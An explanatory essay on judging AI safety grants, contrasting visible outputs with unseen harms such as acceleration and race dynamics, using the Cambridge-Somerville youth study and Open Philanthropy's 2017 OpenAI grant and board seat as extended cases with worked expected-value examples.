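# Visible benefits and unseen harms in judging AI safety projects

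## What can and cannot be seen of an AI safety project

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, whether by accident, through misuse or because people lose control of them. Outside the AI companies, much of this work depends on philanthropic grants. A funder reads a proposal, pays a team for a year or two, and then has to judge whether the money did any good. The funder can usually see what the project produced, but rarely whether it also made matters worse, for instance by helping AI companies move faster. A funder that judges only by what it can see may therefore pay for net-negative projects, meaning ones that do more harm than good overall.

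### Who pays, and what comes back

AI safety has few funders, and one is far larger than the rest. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest from a grantmaking platform, lists 232 AI safety grants worth $409 million in 2025 from Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late that year. That is about 70% of the total in the bulletin's table, though the table may count some money twice. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, directed about $60 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose money has come mostly from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, gave about $35 million. The Long-Term Future Fund, which for years backed individuals and new projects, gave $1.2 million that year and closed in August 2026.

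The money pays for technical research on making AI systems trustworthy and controllable, and for governance and policy work, as Coefficient Giving's *Navigating Transformative AI* sets out. It also pays for field-building, which covers training courses, fellowships, events and career advice. In Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of that work reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical safety, security and field-building, and expects more than $1 billion for 2026. The staff have shortened their investigations to spend at that rate. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the lead investigator, and one grant of $10 million went through twelve days after the first conversation.

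After making a grant, a funder learns less about the project than an outsider might expect. *An Update to How We're Thinking About Grant Check-Ins* (Davis, 2018) describes how Open Philanthropy phoned grantees informally about every six months to discuss what had worked, what had been difficult and what came next. The organisation had at first expected to review every grant in depth but dropped the idea. Its giving was "hits-based", meaning that it expected many grants to achieve nothing and a few to achieve a great deal, so the failure of any single grant taught it very little. When a grant came up for renewal, the investigator returned to the questions left open at the start, scored the original predictions, and decided whether more work was worth funding.

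Davis separates "updates" from "impact". An update is news that raises or lowers expectations of a grant, such as a published paper, a filled post or good press coverage. Impact means that the grant made the world better or worse. Most of what a funder hears is updates, and they matter a lot. A biodefence panel supported by Open Philanthropy published 33 recommendations, which came up several times in congressional hearings, and Open Philanthropy renewed its support. Davis adds that grantees in field-building and policy only rarely show clear success or clear failure on the measures the funder cares about most.

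That definition of impact allows for a grant that made the world worse, but Davis limits the category to major milestones that staff were reasonably confident had done good. The only disappointment among the worked examples is a programme that helped 58 Haitian farmers get seasonal work in the United States when it had aimed for 150. None of the examples is a grant that did damage. The limit was a rule for light internal reporting, not a theory of harm, but it shows how a record can end up leaving out harmful grants.

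Grantees' own announcements cover similar things. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), the research organisation reports the commitments it won in 2025 and the expansion of research and field-building that they allow. Papers, hires, events and money raised are visible benefits because an evaluator can observe them and attribute them to the project.

### Acceleration, race dynamics and lost credibility

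People often worry about three kinds of damage from safety projects: acceleration, race dynamics and lost credibility. Acceleration means developing advanced AI systems sooner, which leaves less time to prepare for their risks. Safety projects can cause it because safety overlaps with capabilities, the field's word for what AI systems can do. For example, a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product. Race dynamics are the competition in which each AI developer moves faster or less carefully because the others do. A project can intensify this competition by giving one company an advantage that its rivals feel they have to respond to. Safety projects lose credibility when exaggerated warnings, weak research or misconduct make officials and scientists less willing to listen to the next person who raises the subject, though after a public scandal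 this harm can be the part of a project that people see.

Funders know about these dangers. ARM Fund, a small grantmaker that grew out of the Long-Term Future Fund, explains in *Our grantmaking process* that venture capital investors can usually lose no more than they put in, whereas a bad grant can do harm. The fund therefore tries to screen out work with a high enough chance of doing serious damage. It is particularly concerned about faster AI progress and "safety-washing", which makes dangerous AI look safe and leads to complacency.

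These harms are much harder to find afterwards than to screen for in a proposal. One reason is the number of contributors. Suppose a thousand projects together bring a dangerous system forward by two years. The average project accounts for about eighteen hours of that. No measurement could detect so small a contribution, since forecasters disagree by years about when such a system will arrive, but together these contributions make up the full two years. Race dynamics also have many contributors, and secrecy makes them harder to separate. A company that cuts its testing short does so with several rivals, its investors and its own finances in mind, and outsiders seldom learn which of these tipped the decision. Lost credibility is harder still to trace, because much of it consists of things that don't happen and that nobody reports. For example, an official doesn't return a call, or a good student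 picks another field.

The harm also takes a long time to appear. A published method may take years to reach products, and a trainee may take as long to move from a safety fellowship to a job building more capable models. The funder has calls every six months and decides on renewal every year or two, so the papers and hires appear in time to influence that decision, but the harm usually appears after it.

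There is also no control group. A malaria charity can compare villages that received bed nets with villages that did not, but there is only one AI industry, and nobody can rerun the decade without a particular research programme. A fellowship could choose at random among borderline applicants and follow both those it accepted and those it rejected. This would show something about its effect on careers but almost nothing about its effect on the pace of AI development, which is the same for both groups.

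Nobody has the job of reporting the harm a project does. The grantee wants the grant renewed, the staff member who recommended it wants to have been right, and a company that gained a few weeks has no reason to complain. The pressure to overstate begins with the application. *Grant applications and grand narratives*, written from the applicant's side, objects to a system in which people must exaggerate their impact or go without funding. The harm from acceleration is spread across more or less everyone, so no single person has enough at stake in one grant to investigate it.

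### What would have happened anyway

Even perfect records of what happened would not be enough to determine a project's effect, which is the difference between what happened and the counterfactual, or what would have happened without the project. Evaluators can't observe the counterfactual, so they have to imagine it, for benefits as well as harms. Davis gives an example from animal welfare. Campaign groups that Open Philanthropy had funded with $3 million secured pledges from over 200 American companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens, affecting an estimated 225 million birds. This benefit was highly visible, but Davis notes that much or all of it may have been inevitable once the earliest pledges, which came before the funding, were in place.

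Judging an AI safety project requires imagining how companies will respond to it. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium analysis* (2026), a forum post, offers a simple model in which AI companies have commercial reasons to invest in safety, because accidents bring lawsuits, regulation and a damaged brand. They spend on safety until another dollar on it earns them as much as another dollar on capabilities. If a charity then funds safety work that a company would have done itself, the funding produces a real paper but has roughly zero counterfactual effect. It may even do slight harm, since the company can spend the money it saves on capabilities. According to the post, this harm is probably not large because safety budgets are so small, and neglecting the mechanism has probably caused few funding mistakes so far.

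The same post has a second, broader model, in which visible accidents make companies and governments more alert, alertness produces more safety effort, and more effort produces fewer visible accidents. A project that prevents small accidents may thus also weaken the response that those accidents would have provoked. Both models are simplifications, as the author says, and the second relies on the strong assumption that governments react well to bad news. But they show that our judgment of a project depends heavily on how much we imagine would change without it. The project looks useful if we assume everybody else would have behaved the same, but its effect may vanish or change direction once we include how others would have reacted.

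If a safety team publishes a method that a rival laboratory was about to publish, it brings the method's effects, good and bad, forward by a few months at most. An evaluator who excuses a project's harms because they would have happened anyway must apply the same reasoning to its benefits.

Sometimes it is unclear whether an effect is good or bad, and a better estimate of its size would not help. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, from the winter of 2020–21, gives two examples. Tighter regulation of AI in the United States and Europe might reduce the risk of catastrophe, or it might increase the risk by favouring development in states with lower safety standards. Faster AI development might help, because economic growth makes politics less zero-sum, or it might leave too little time to find and test solutions. Open Philanthropy did not know whether achieving these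 intermediate goals "and many others" would be good or bad for society in the long run. It called this sign uncertainty and said it had met it more often in governance than in technical research. Even for the governance work it singled out as probably helpful, it presumed that each effect was very small, and it typically still had some doubt about the sign.

Manifund reports that in 2026 the organisers of the Survival and Flourishing Fund set up a panel of nine outside participants and asked it about some 30 to 35 proposed grants where people disagreed about whether the good effects would outweigh the bad. Panel members could give a positive or negative opinion or abstain, and their opinions were not binding.

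Open Philanthropy also worked out what a chance of harm does to the value of a grant. Take a grant of $1 million with a 60% chance of doing nothing and a 40% chance of creating 100 units of benefit. Its expected value is

0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 100 = 40 units.

Now turn a third of the failures into damage, so that the chances are 40% for nothing, 20% for a loss of 100 units and 40% for a gain of 100:

0.4 × 0 + 0.2 × (−100) + 0.4 × 100 = 20 units.

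A unit of benefit costs $50,000 rather than $25,000 with the grant that could do harm, even though that grant is still twice as likely to do great good as great harm. Open Philanthropy concluded that a hits-based funder can tolerate more grants that achieve nothing than grants that do damage.

A funder cannot distinguish an unseen loss of 100 units from a grant that achieved nothing. After a hundred grants of either sort, the funder would have recorded about forty successes and sixty disappointments, and would value both sorts at 40. More experience would only make the funder more confident in the wrong number. The problem gets worse if one allows for a rare disaster that outweighs many good grants, or for grants that fail together because they share a mistake.

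### How the funding tilts

Suppose that a funder has four proposals and can afford two. The figures are invented and the units do not matter.

| Project | Visible benefit | Unseen harm | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 12 | −2 |
| B | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| C | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| D | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Ranking by visible benefit, the funder picks A and B. It believes it has bought 17 units but has bought only 3. B and C would have given it 10, and even C and D, the two proposals it turned down, would have given it 8.

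Marking every project down by the same percentage, on the grounds that everyone exaggerates, does not help the funder choose between them. If all four scores are cut by 40%, they become 6, 4.2, 3 and 1.8, in the same order as before, and the funder still picks A and B. A uniform cut can make things worse if the funder also has a minimum score. With a minimum of 4 and a cut of 50%, the scores are 5, 3.5, 2.5 and 1.5, and only A qualifies.

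Harm therefore distorts the ranking only when it differs between projects by more than their visible benefits do. If every project did harm equal to 30% of its visible benefit, the funder would overestimate its achievements but still choose the right two. A's visible benefit is 5 units higher than C's, so A should rank above C unless its harm exceeds C's by more than 5. With a harm of 3, A would be worth 7 and would belong at the top. The funder therefore does not need to know that A's harm is 12, only whether it exceeds C's by more than 5, which is much easier to judge, though still not easy.

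If D had been the harmful project, the funder would have rejected it anyway and lost nothing. The tilt towards harmful projects is therefore a worry to the extent that harm is concentrated among the proposals that look best. There is some reason to expect this in AI safety, because research that companies adopt and training programmes that attract very able people have more influence, both good and bad, than projects that nobody notices. This is a plausible guess about the field, but the arithmetic does not establish it.

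### Putting a number on what nobody observes

An evaluator might reply that none of this amounts to bias, because no one has to score an unseen harm as zero. A sensible person would subtract from the benefits a prior estimate of the harm, meaning a best guess made before seeing any evidence about the particular project. These estimates would be uncertain and sometimes badly wrong, but they would not be consistently too high or too low.

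The bias comes from treating unobserved harm as no harm. People do make this mistake. In the discussion of *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, which is about a training programme's funding troubles, a past participant had "a hard time seeing how the program could be net negative". The worst case the participant could think of was that people might find out they disliked one type of research, which would waste their summer but harm nobody else. The participant said this was a personal opinion with no further research behind it. Professional funders have more careful written methods. Open Philanthropy's calculation includes a negative term, and the ARM Fund screens for damage. They are more likely to treat unobserved harm as zero later, at renewal, when the file lists what the grantee produced but no harms.

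A prior estimate of harm helps the funder choose between projects only if it differs from project to project. Suppose the evaluator knows that the four projects do 14 units of harm in total, an average of 3.5, and subtracts 3.5 from each score. The scores become 6.5, 3.5, 1.5 and −0.5. They sum to 11, the true total, so the evaluator is unbiased about the group, but the ranking is unchanged. The funder still picks A and B, expects a total of 10 and gets 3. It now also regards D as harmful, although D is worth 3.

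Now suppose the evaluator knows that research companies can put straight into their products does 8 units of harm on average, that A is research of this kind, and that other projects do about 1. The scores become 2, 6, 4 and 2, and the funder picks B and C. All four harm estimates are wrong (A's is too low by 4, B's is too low by 1, and the other two are too high by 1), but the decision is right because the estimates separate A from the rest. If nothing observable beforehand could have separated A from the rest, then choosing it was bad luck, and no method of evaluation would have prevented it. The practical test of a proposed correction is therefore whether it gives different projects different harm estimates, and whether those reflect real differences in harm.

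Another objection is that the benefits are also unseen. The field aims to avert a disaster, and nobody can observe a disaster that did not occur. If benefits and harms are both hidden, it is unclear why funding would favor harmful projects.

Most harms of an AI safety project lack the visible stand-ins that its benefits have. Open Philanthropy's account begins with the Nunn-Lugar Act of 1991, under which the United States helped former Soviet states dismantle their nuclear weapons. Two foundations had paid for the task force that produced an influential report. Its authors briefed Senators Nunn and Lugar, and the legislation followed within the year. By 2013 the programme had eliminated more than 7,616 warheads. The real benefit, some number of nuclear explosions that never took place, is invisible. A dismantled warhead is a good stand-in for it because having fewer loose warheads leads fairly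 directly to less danger.

In AI safety, the steps between a grant and its final outcome are longer and more numerous. A grant produces a paper, which may influence an engineer or an official, who may change a decision, which may one day matter. The funder can count the paper. Coefficient Giving similarly calls its spending figures "a proxy" for the number of promising opportunities it is finding, and its *2025 Letter from the CEO* lists a rise of over 50% in total giving among the year's achievements. No one keeps a matching tally of weeks of acceleration or of officials who stopped listening. Grantees have every reason to collect proxies for the good they do and no reason to collect them for the harm, so the harm is harder to see, even though both final outcomes are out of view.

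The objection is partly right, because projects can have unseen benefits too. If D had another 6 units of unseen benefit, it would be worth 9 and would be the best of the four, but a funder ranking by visible results would miss it. Such a ranking can overrate projects with unseen harms and underrate those with unseen benefits, and which error dominates is an empirical question about the particular field.

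Sign uncertainty, or not knowing whether an effect is good or bad, makes visible results a doubtful stand-in for a project's benefits. When a policy group helps to pass a bill tightening AI regulation, the funder can observe the bill, date it and perhaps trace the group's part in it. By Open Philanthropy's own account, the funder might still not know whether the bill was beneficial or harmful.

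## The Cambridge-Somerville youth programme, whose harm only a control group revealed

In 1939 social workers in Massachusetts began visiting more than 300 boys at home, hoping to keep them from turning to crime. Thirty years after the programme ended, most of the former participants who answered a question about it said it had helped them. But when researchers compared the visited boys with similar boys whom the social workers had not visited, the unvisited group had done better on several measures. This is the best-known measured case of a programme that looked good to the people involved but may have done harm.

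### Matched pairs and coin tosses

Richard Clarke Cabot, a physician who taught clinical medicine and social ethics at Harvard, founded the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study in 1935. *Cohort Profile* (Welsh, Zane and colleagues, 2022) traces his interest to research which found that 80% of men from a Massachusetts reformatory reoffended. Cabot concluded that reform came too late and wanted to reach boys before they broke the law. His remedy was "directed friendship", in which a paid counsellor became a steady influence in a boy's life. Cabot set up a study that could have proved him wrong, although Geoff Sayre-McCord says in *When Helping Hurts*, a radio episode about the study, that he was convinced such mentoring worked but had no evidence for it.

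Schools, churches, welfare agencies and the police referred nearly 2,000 boys to the programme. To avoid labelling participants as delinquents, the staff accepted "average" boys as well as "difficult" ones. Psychologists rated each boy on 142 variables, including health, intelligence, aggressiveness and home life, and used the ratings to form 325 pairs of similar boys aged 5 to 13. A coin toss decided which boy in each pair would get a counsellor. The other boy got no services and only supplied information about himself.

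Matching makes two groups alike in measured characteristics. The coin toss also tends to balance unmeasured influences, such as having a kind uncle or a violent neighbour. If the groups later differ by more than chance would explain, the programme is the likely cause.

The staff did not follow this design perfectly. They matched eight boys after the programme had begun, and they put brothers in the same group. Gottfredson (2010), in *Deviancy training*, adds that for most boys the staff lined up the pairs in sets, usually of eight or nine, and made one random choice for the whole set rather than for each pair.

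Counsellors visited each family about twice a month for an average of five and a half years. They took the boys on trips, advised parents and arranged help from specialists. More than half the boys received tutoring, and over 100 received medical or psychiatric care. A quarter of the boys went to summer camp according to one account, and almost half according to another. Wartime shortages forced the staff to cut the study to 253 pairs in 1942 and end the programme in 1945.

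### What the men reported and what the records showed

The first two follow-ups found neither benefit nor harm. By 1948, three years after the programme ended, 96 of the 325 treated boys had appeared in court, compared with 92 of the 325 controls. The treated boys faced 264 charges and the controls 216, a difference small enough to be due to chance. By 1956, courts had convicted 107 of the 253 treated men of a serious crime, compared with 95 of the controls, though the treated men had slightly fewer convictions in total. According to Gottfredson, the people involved in the first evaluation expected the benefits to appear as the boys matured.

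Joan McCord, a criminologist who had worked on the second follow-up, traced the men again in 1975 and 1976, when they were in their forties, and reported the results in *A Thirty-Year Follow-up of Treatment Effects* (1978). Her team found records for 480 of the 506 men and sent questionnaires, which 113 treated men and 122 controls returned. Two-thirds of the treated men who replied said the programme had helped them, for instance by keeping them out of trouble. They made up only about 75 of the 253 men in the treatment group, and men with fond memories of their counsellors may have been more willing to reply.

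The records did not support them. The table gives the main comparisons as Gottfredson reports them.

| Outcome | Men compared | Treated | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least two crimes on record | Men with a criminal record | 78% | 67% |
| White-collar or professional job | Men who returned the questionnaire | 29% | 43% |
| Had died | All | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Treatment for alcoholism | All | 7% | 8% |
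| Mental hospital treatment for other conditions | All | 8.3% | 8.3% |

Equal numbers of treated men and controls had a conviction, but the treated offenders were more likely to have offended repeatedly. Equal numbers had died, but the treated men had died about six years younger on average. Treated men who had been in mental hospitals had more serious diagnoses than controls who had. In the questionnaires, treated men reported more alcoholism and stress-related illness, such as high blood pressure. The groups did not differ in life satisfaction, use of leisure, political views or many other respects. Northeastern University's *Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study*, the study's official page, states that the treated men did not do better on any outcome.

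An evaluator with data only on the treated men could not have reached this result. About 71% of those who replied did not have a white-collar job, but they came from poor, factory-dominated districts, so that figure alone might have looked like a modest success or a modest failure. It looks bad only when compared with the 57% among the controls.

Gottfredson describes a similar gap between opinion and measured results in a later programme, Project PATHE, which ran in schools in Charleston, South Carolina, from 1980 to 1983. The project combined school-wide changes with counselling and tutoring for at-risk pupils. The pupils who received this individual help were chosen at random from 1,161 who had been referred. Depending on the school, between 62% and 94% of the teachers surveyed agreed that the project had improved discipline. But in six of the seven schools, the pupils who received individual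 help showed more problem behaviour than the controls, and overall they reported significantly more involvement with drugs.

The teachers may still have been right, because they were judging the whole project, and its school-wide changes did appear to reduce delinquency. The individual help also raised graduation rates. Among final-year pupils, 76% of those who received it graduated, compared with 42% of those who did not. An evaluator who looked only at graduation would have correctly found a benefit but missed the drug use.

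### Summer camps and peer influence

McCord first suggested several ways friendly counselling might do harm. The boys might have come to depend on help that later stopped, or to see themselves as people who needed it. They might have absorbed values from their counsellors that conflicted with those at home, or formed hopes that their later lives did not meet. When she tested these ideas against the questionnaires, she found some support only for the idea of unmet hopes, since treated men were more likely to be unhappy with their jobs and marriages.

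In 1999 McCord and the psychologists Thomas Dishion and François Poulin proposed another explanation, which they called deviancy training. Boys who boast to each other about breaking rules get laughter and approval, which encourages them to break more. Counsellors worked with most boys one at a time, but summer camp put boys together for weeks with little supervision. Boys who had gone to camp once did no worse than their matched controls. Gottfredson reports that boys who had gone more than once had ten times as many bad outcomes as their matched controls.

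That ratio is striking, but counsellors, not a coin toss, decided who went to camp, and they may have sent the boys who were already getting into trouble. The matched controls do not solve this problem, because nobody had chosen a control for camp based on his behaviour at the time. There is also no record of what the boys said to each other at camp.

Gottfredson's own work on after-school programmes provides better evidence that deviancy training happens at all. Her team saw pupils rewarding each other's talk of rule-breaking, mostly during loosely organised activities, when there was also more violence. Having more adults present did not stop it. These findings make the camp explanation plausible, but they do not show that it accounts for what happened in the 1940s. Youth Today, which covers youth work, reports that in a dispute over whether group programmes for young people are harmful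 in general, others stretched the theory further than its originators had intended.

### How strong the evidence of harm is

McCord compared the groups on a great many outcomes, and some would have differed by chance. If a programme has no effect and a researcher tests 20 unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

Such false alarms should favour the treated group about as often as the controls, but all of McCord's significant differences favoured the controls. This is some evidence that the programme did harm, but it is weaker than it seems because her outcomes were related. A man who drinks heavily is also more likely to lose a good job, fall ill and die young, so a few extra heavy drinkers among the treated men could have produced several of the differences.

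Several of the differences also come from only part of the sample. The figure for repeat offending covers only men with a criminal record, and the figure for age at death covers only about 24 men in each group. More than half of the men did not return the questionnaire, so the figure for jobs leaves them out. The coin toss made the full groups comparable, but not necessarily these smaller ones.

The 1942 cut may have biased the comparison more. According to Gottfredson, the staff dropped some 60 treated boys because they were doing well and needed little help, and dropped each boy's partner with him. The treated group therefore lost known successes, while the control group lost boys whose progress nobody had checked. This would make the remaining treated boys look worse than the remaining controls even if the programme had done nothing. Welsh and colleagues list other reasons for dropping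 boys, such as travel distance and lack of cooperation, and note that the remaining groups did not differ significantly. They also quote Gottfredson's earlier observation that the small differences favoured the controls on 19 of 20 variables. The 1948 count of court appearances avoids this problem because it covers all 325 pairs, and it shows almost no difference.

McCord's method has also been criticised because in 1978 she compared the two groups as wholes, so when she could not find a man, his partner stayed in the analysis. The missing men were almost evenly divided, 12 treated and 14 controls, so this can't have mattered much. Her 1981 analysis compared complete pairs and again found harm. Zimmerman, Welsh and Zane later re-analysed the offending records by pairs to see whether the result depended on the measure of offending, but their conference abstract doesn't include the results.

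Brandon Welsh, who now directs the study, followed up the men when the survivors were 84 to 92. In *Association of a Crime Prevention Program for Boys With Mortality 72 Years*, Welsh, Zane and colleagues (2019) found that 446 of the 506 men had died, and compared 235 complete pairs. Treated men were 1.05 times as likely as controls to have died, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of 0.99 to 1.11, and 1.15 times as likely to have died before 40 (0.55 to 2.43). Among pairs in which both men had died, treated men were 1.19 times as likely to have died of an unnatural cause, such as an accident or suicide (0.65 to 2.18). Treated men's risk of dying at any given age was 1.18 times that of the controls (0.98 to 1.41). None of these differences is statistically significant, and Welsh and colleagues conclude that the harm McCord saw in middle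 age did not persist.

The figures do not rule out harm, however. All four estimates are in the direction of harm, and most of the intervals are wide enough to include a serious effect. The first figure was almost bound to be close to 1, since nearly everyone had died. The figure for early death is more informative. The excess in McCord's data was among deaths before 35, but the lowest cut-off in the later study was 40. By that age, 18 treated men and 14 controls had died. Men who died young stay in the count, so the excess could not have faded as a gap in income might. Either later deaths diluted it or it was partly chance. Farrington and Hawkins, in a commentary that Welsh and colleagues cite, suggest that the original effects were rather weak.

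The crime finding has had no comparable long-term test. Welsh's team was still studying lifetime offending in 2022, and Welsh (2025), in *The Longitudinal‐Experimental Design and the Development and Prevention of Criminal Offending*, still treats the harms in middle age as real and peer influence as a likely cause. There is good evidence that the programme did not improve these men's lives on average, but only moderate evidence that it made their lives worse.

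### What carries over to AI safety projects

Testimony is weak evidence for AI safety projects too, whether or not the Cambridge-Somerville programme did harm. A former participant knows what his counsellor did for him, but he doesn't know how his life would have gone otherwise. Even if the programme's average effect was zero, most of those who replied credited it with help that the records do not show. Some may have been right about themselves, if the programme helped some boys and hurt others, but their answers could not show whether it did more good than harm overall. Likewise, a researcher who says that an AI safety fellowship changed their career doesn't know how it would have gone without the fellowship. Staff can't show that a project helped by pointing to years of hard work either, because the counsellors also worked hard, and records of their effort didn't show whether the boys were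 better off.

Detecting the harm also took time. Even with a control group, researchers found none three or eleven years after the programme ended. A funder deciding on renewal after a year or two would have seen no reason to stop.

In *Cures That Harm*, McCord (2003) argues that evaluators should test social programmes for safety as well as benefit, as drug companies must test medicines. She points out that regulators and trade bodies can reprimand a company for selling an inadequately tested drug, but social programmes face no similar sanction. AI safety funders can ask whether a project does harm, but they can't compare the AI industry with a control group because there is only one AI industry.

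The study also can't show how often well-meant projects do harm, in AI safety or any other field, because it became famous for its unexpected, harmful result.

AI safety projects also differ in whom they might harm. The Cambridge-Somerville programme mainly harmed its participants, whose names appeared in court, hospital and death records. The feared harms of AI safety projects, such as acceleration, fall mostly on outsiders. A fellow who goes on to build more capable models at an AI company may be right that the fellowship helped them, and a funder who ran a randomised trial of fellows' careers would count them as a success.

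## The grant to OpenAI and the first investments in Anthropic

AI safety donors have also funded two companies that now compete to build the most capable AI systems. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory less than two years old. In 2021 Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor, invested in Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had just founded. People who know this history well still disagree about whether the money did good or harm, mostly because they disagree about what would have happened without it.

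### What Open Philanthropy paid for

The grant gave OpenAI $10 million a year for three years, to spend as it chose. Open Philanthropy wrote in *OpenAI General Support* (2017) that it expected most of the benefit to come from a partnership rather than from the money. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other board member. He planned to visit about once a week and to argue for more research on alignment, which means making AI systems do what people intend.

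Open Philanthropy wanted to be close to one of the few labs trying to build transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world on a very large scale. It thought only OpenAI and DeepMind clearly qualified. If such AI arrived within twenty years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than organisations that worked only on reducing risk. A partnership would also make safety work look more legitimate and improve career prospects for people who wanted to do it.

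Open Philanthropy did name some risks. OpenAI had launched with an emphasis on distributing AI widely, which Open Philanthropy thought could reduce the danger or increase it, for instance if laboratories needed to keep some breakthroughs secret. It no longer knew of any clear disagreements with OpenAI's leaders, but thought new ones could arise. It also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

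The grant write-up did not mention acceleration or a race between companies, even though it noted that most of OpenAI's work was advancing the state of the art. An unrestricted grant helps pay for whatever the recipient mainly does. The write-up listed legitimacy and better careers only as benefits, although the same endorsement could draw able people into making AI more capable.

Open Philanthropy planned to ask later whether OpenAI still looked like a leading group, judged partly by how likely it was to make progress towards transformative AI. Faster progress at OpenAI would therefore have counted in the grant's favour. The other questions covered changes in OpenAI's activities, changes in Open Philanthropy's own thinking, and how far the two organisations agreed. A reviewer could have answered all of these questions and rated the grant highly without considering whether it had sped up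 AI development.

Despite the omission, people at Open Philanthropy may have thought about acceleration. The funder wrote that it would be prohibitively difficult to communicate all its thinking about the grant's size. OpenAI's staff also reviewed the text before publication, which would make it awkward to discuss how OpenAI might do damage.

Open Philanthropy could also have made a smaller grant for safety research alone. OpenAI had first approached it about money for that purpose, and Open Philanthropy responded by proposing general support and a partnership. The grant's effect therefore depends on whether one compares it with the smaller grant or with no grant. The smaller grant would have contributed less to capabilities, but it would probably not have come with a board seat.

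Within weeks, Hoffman (2017) identified a different drawback of the grant in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*. He argued that if the money meant little to OpenAI, it must have been getting something else, and that this was the funder's public backing for it as a safety project. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined.

### From the board seat to Altman's removal

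Little is known about what Karnofsky achieved on the board. A commenter on the funder's side, who had reread messages from 2016 and spoken to Karnofsky, said Karnofsky had made room for safety and governance concerns and encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on them. The commenter added that anyone's counterfactual influence on a board is hard to establish. Another commenter recalled an Open Philanthropy staff member saying the seat had led to good changes that she could not describe for legal reasons. The seat was a visible benefit, but any good that came of it is nearly as hard to observe as the harm.

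Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in the autumn of 2021. According to Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, he cited a potential conflict of interest because his wife, Daniela Amodei, was helping to start Anthropic. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board that September. Loeber infers that Karnofsky chose her as his successor, but no public record confirms it, and it is unclear whether Open Philanthropy still had any claim to the seat.

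OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Toner has said that the board learned of the release on Twitter (Hetzner 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). In an interview with the Swiss broadcaster SRF, *Ex-Verwaltungsrätin von OpenAI Helen Toner über Folgen von KI*, she said a race to the bottom followed, in which Google and other companies skipped internal safety procedures to release similar products quickly. This is one participant's account, and she did not say which procedures they skipped. If she is right, OpenAI made its most important contribution to race dynamics without the knowledge of Toner, who may have inherited Open Philanthropy's board seat.

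A year later the board dismissed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Toner told SRF that the directors had stopped trusting him and were not getting the information they needed to do their job. Tasha McCauley, who voted with her, gave a similar account in court in 2026. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), she also described growing doubts about whether the non-profit board had meaningful oversight of the company's for-profit arm. CBS News reports that Altman returned within days and that both women lost their seats. Altman has said that the board had the legal power to fire him but that "in practice it didn't quite work" (California Insider, *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*).

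According to a New York Times report that Willison quotes in *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding*, the researchers who went on to found Anthropic had asked OpenAI's board to push Altman out before his eventual ouster. They left when this attempt failed.

In hindsight, these events weaken the case for the seat. They do less damage to the case for Open Philanthropy's decision in 2017, since a seat can be worth having even if a later occupant uses it badly or loses a fight that nobody could have won. A defender of the grant drew this distinction on 18 November 2023, the day after the dismissal. He worried that Altman would start a less careful laboratory or, as happened within the week, would come back and remove the safety-minded directors, but he still thought that some influence over OpenAI had been a good bet.

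### The dispute over the grant's sign

The same defender had made the strongest public case for the grant that July, in a forum thread called *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?* (2023). He called it quite likely Open Philanthropy's best grant by counterfactual impact. It cost little, and the seat had made OpenAI easier to influence, which he believed had led to more emphasis on alignment. The main downside he could imagine was an implicit endorsement that drew people to OpenAI from effective altruism, the movement that has supplied much of AI safety's money and staff. He guessed that their presence there had done more good than harm.

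Another commenter, Nick Laing, objected that both this defence and the original write-up had left out acceleration. He argued that even if the grant made OpenAI safer, adding as little as 0.001% to the speed of the race could make the grant strongly net-negative. The defender replied that making the race 0.001% faster and OpenAI 5% more focused on alignment would be an amazingly good trade, but he thought the true speed-up was far more than 0.001%. He estimated the acceleration from safety-motivated people working at OpenAI at six months to three years, but noted that most of them would have been there without the grant.

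The two percentages can't be compared until both are expressed in the same unit, such as the chance of a catastrophe. The following inputs are invented. Suppose that fifteen years remained in 2017 before AI became dangerous, and that each year of lost preparation adds 1 percentage point to the chance of catastrophe. Suppose also that OpenAI had a one-in-four chance of building the first dangerous system, and that the extra focus on alignment would in that case lower the risk by 0.2 points. The benefit of the extra focus is then

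0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05 percentage points,

and the grant breaks even if it brought dangerous AI forward by 0.05 years, or about eighteen days.

| Acceleration caused by the grant | Added risk, in points | Compared with a benefit of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% of fifteen years (about 80 minutes) | 0.00015 | Benefit over 300 times larger |
| 0.1% of fifteen years (5.5 days) | 0.015 | Benefit about 3 times larger |
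| 1% of a three-year speed-up (11 days) | 0.03 | Benefit about 1.7 times larger |
| 10% of a six-month speed-up (18 days) | 0.05 | Equal |
| 10% of a three-year speed-up (3.6 months) | 0.3 | Harm 6 times larger |

On these inputs, the defender is right about the trade as he stated it. Laing said his instinct was that a 0.1% speed-up would be worse than the 5% gain, though a decent counterargument could change his mind. For the speed-up to be worse with the other inputs unchanged, each lost year would have to add more than about 3.3 points of risk, which some people in the field believe it does.

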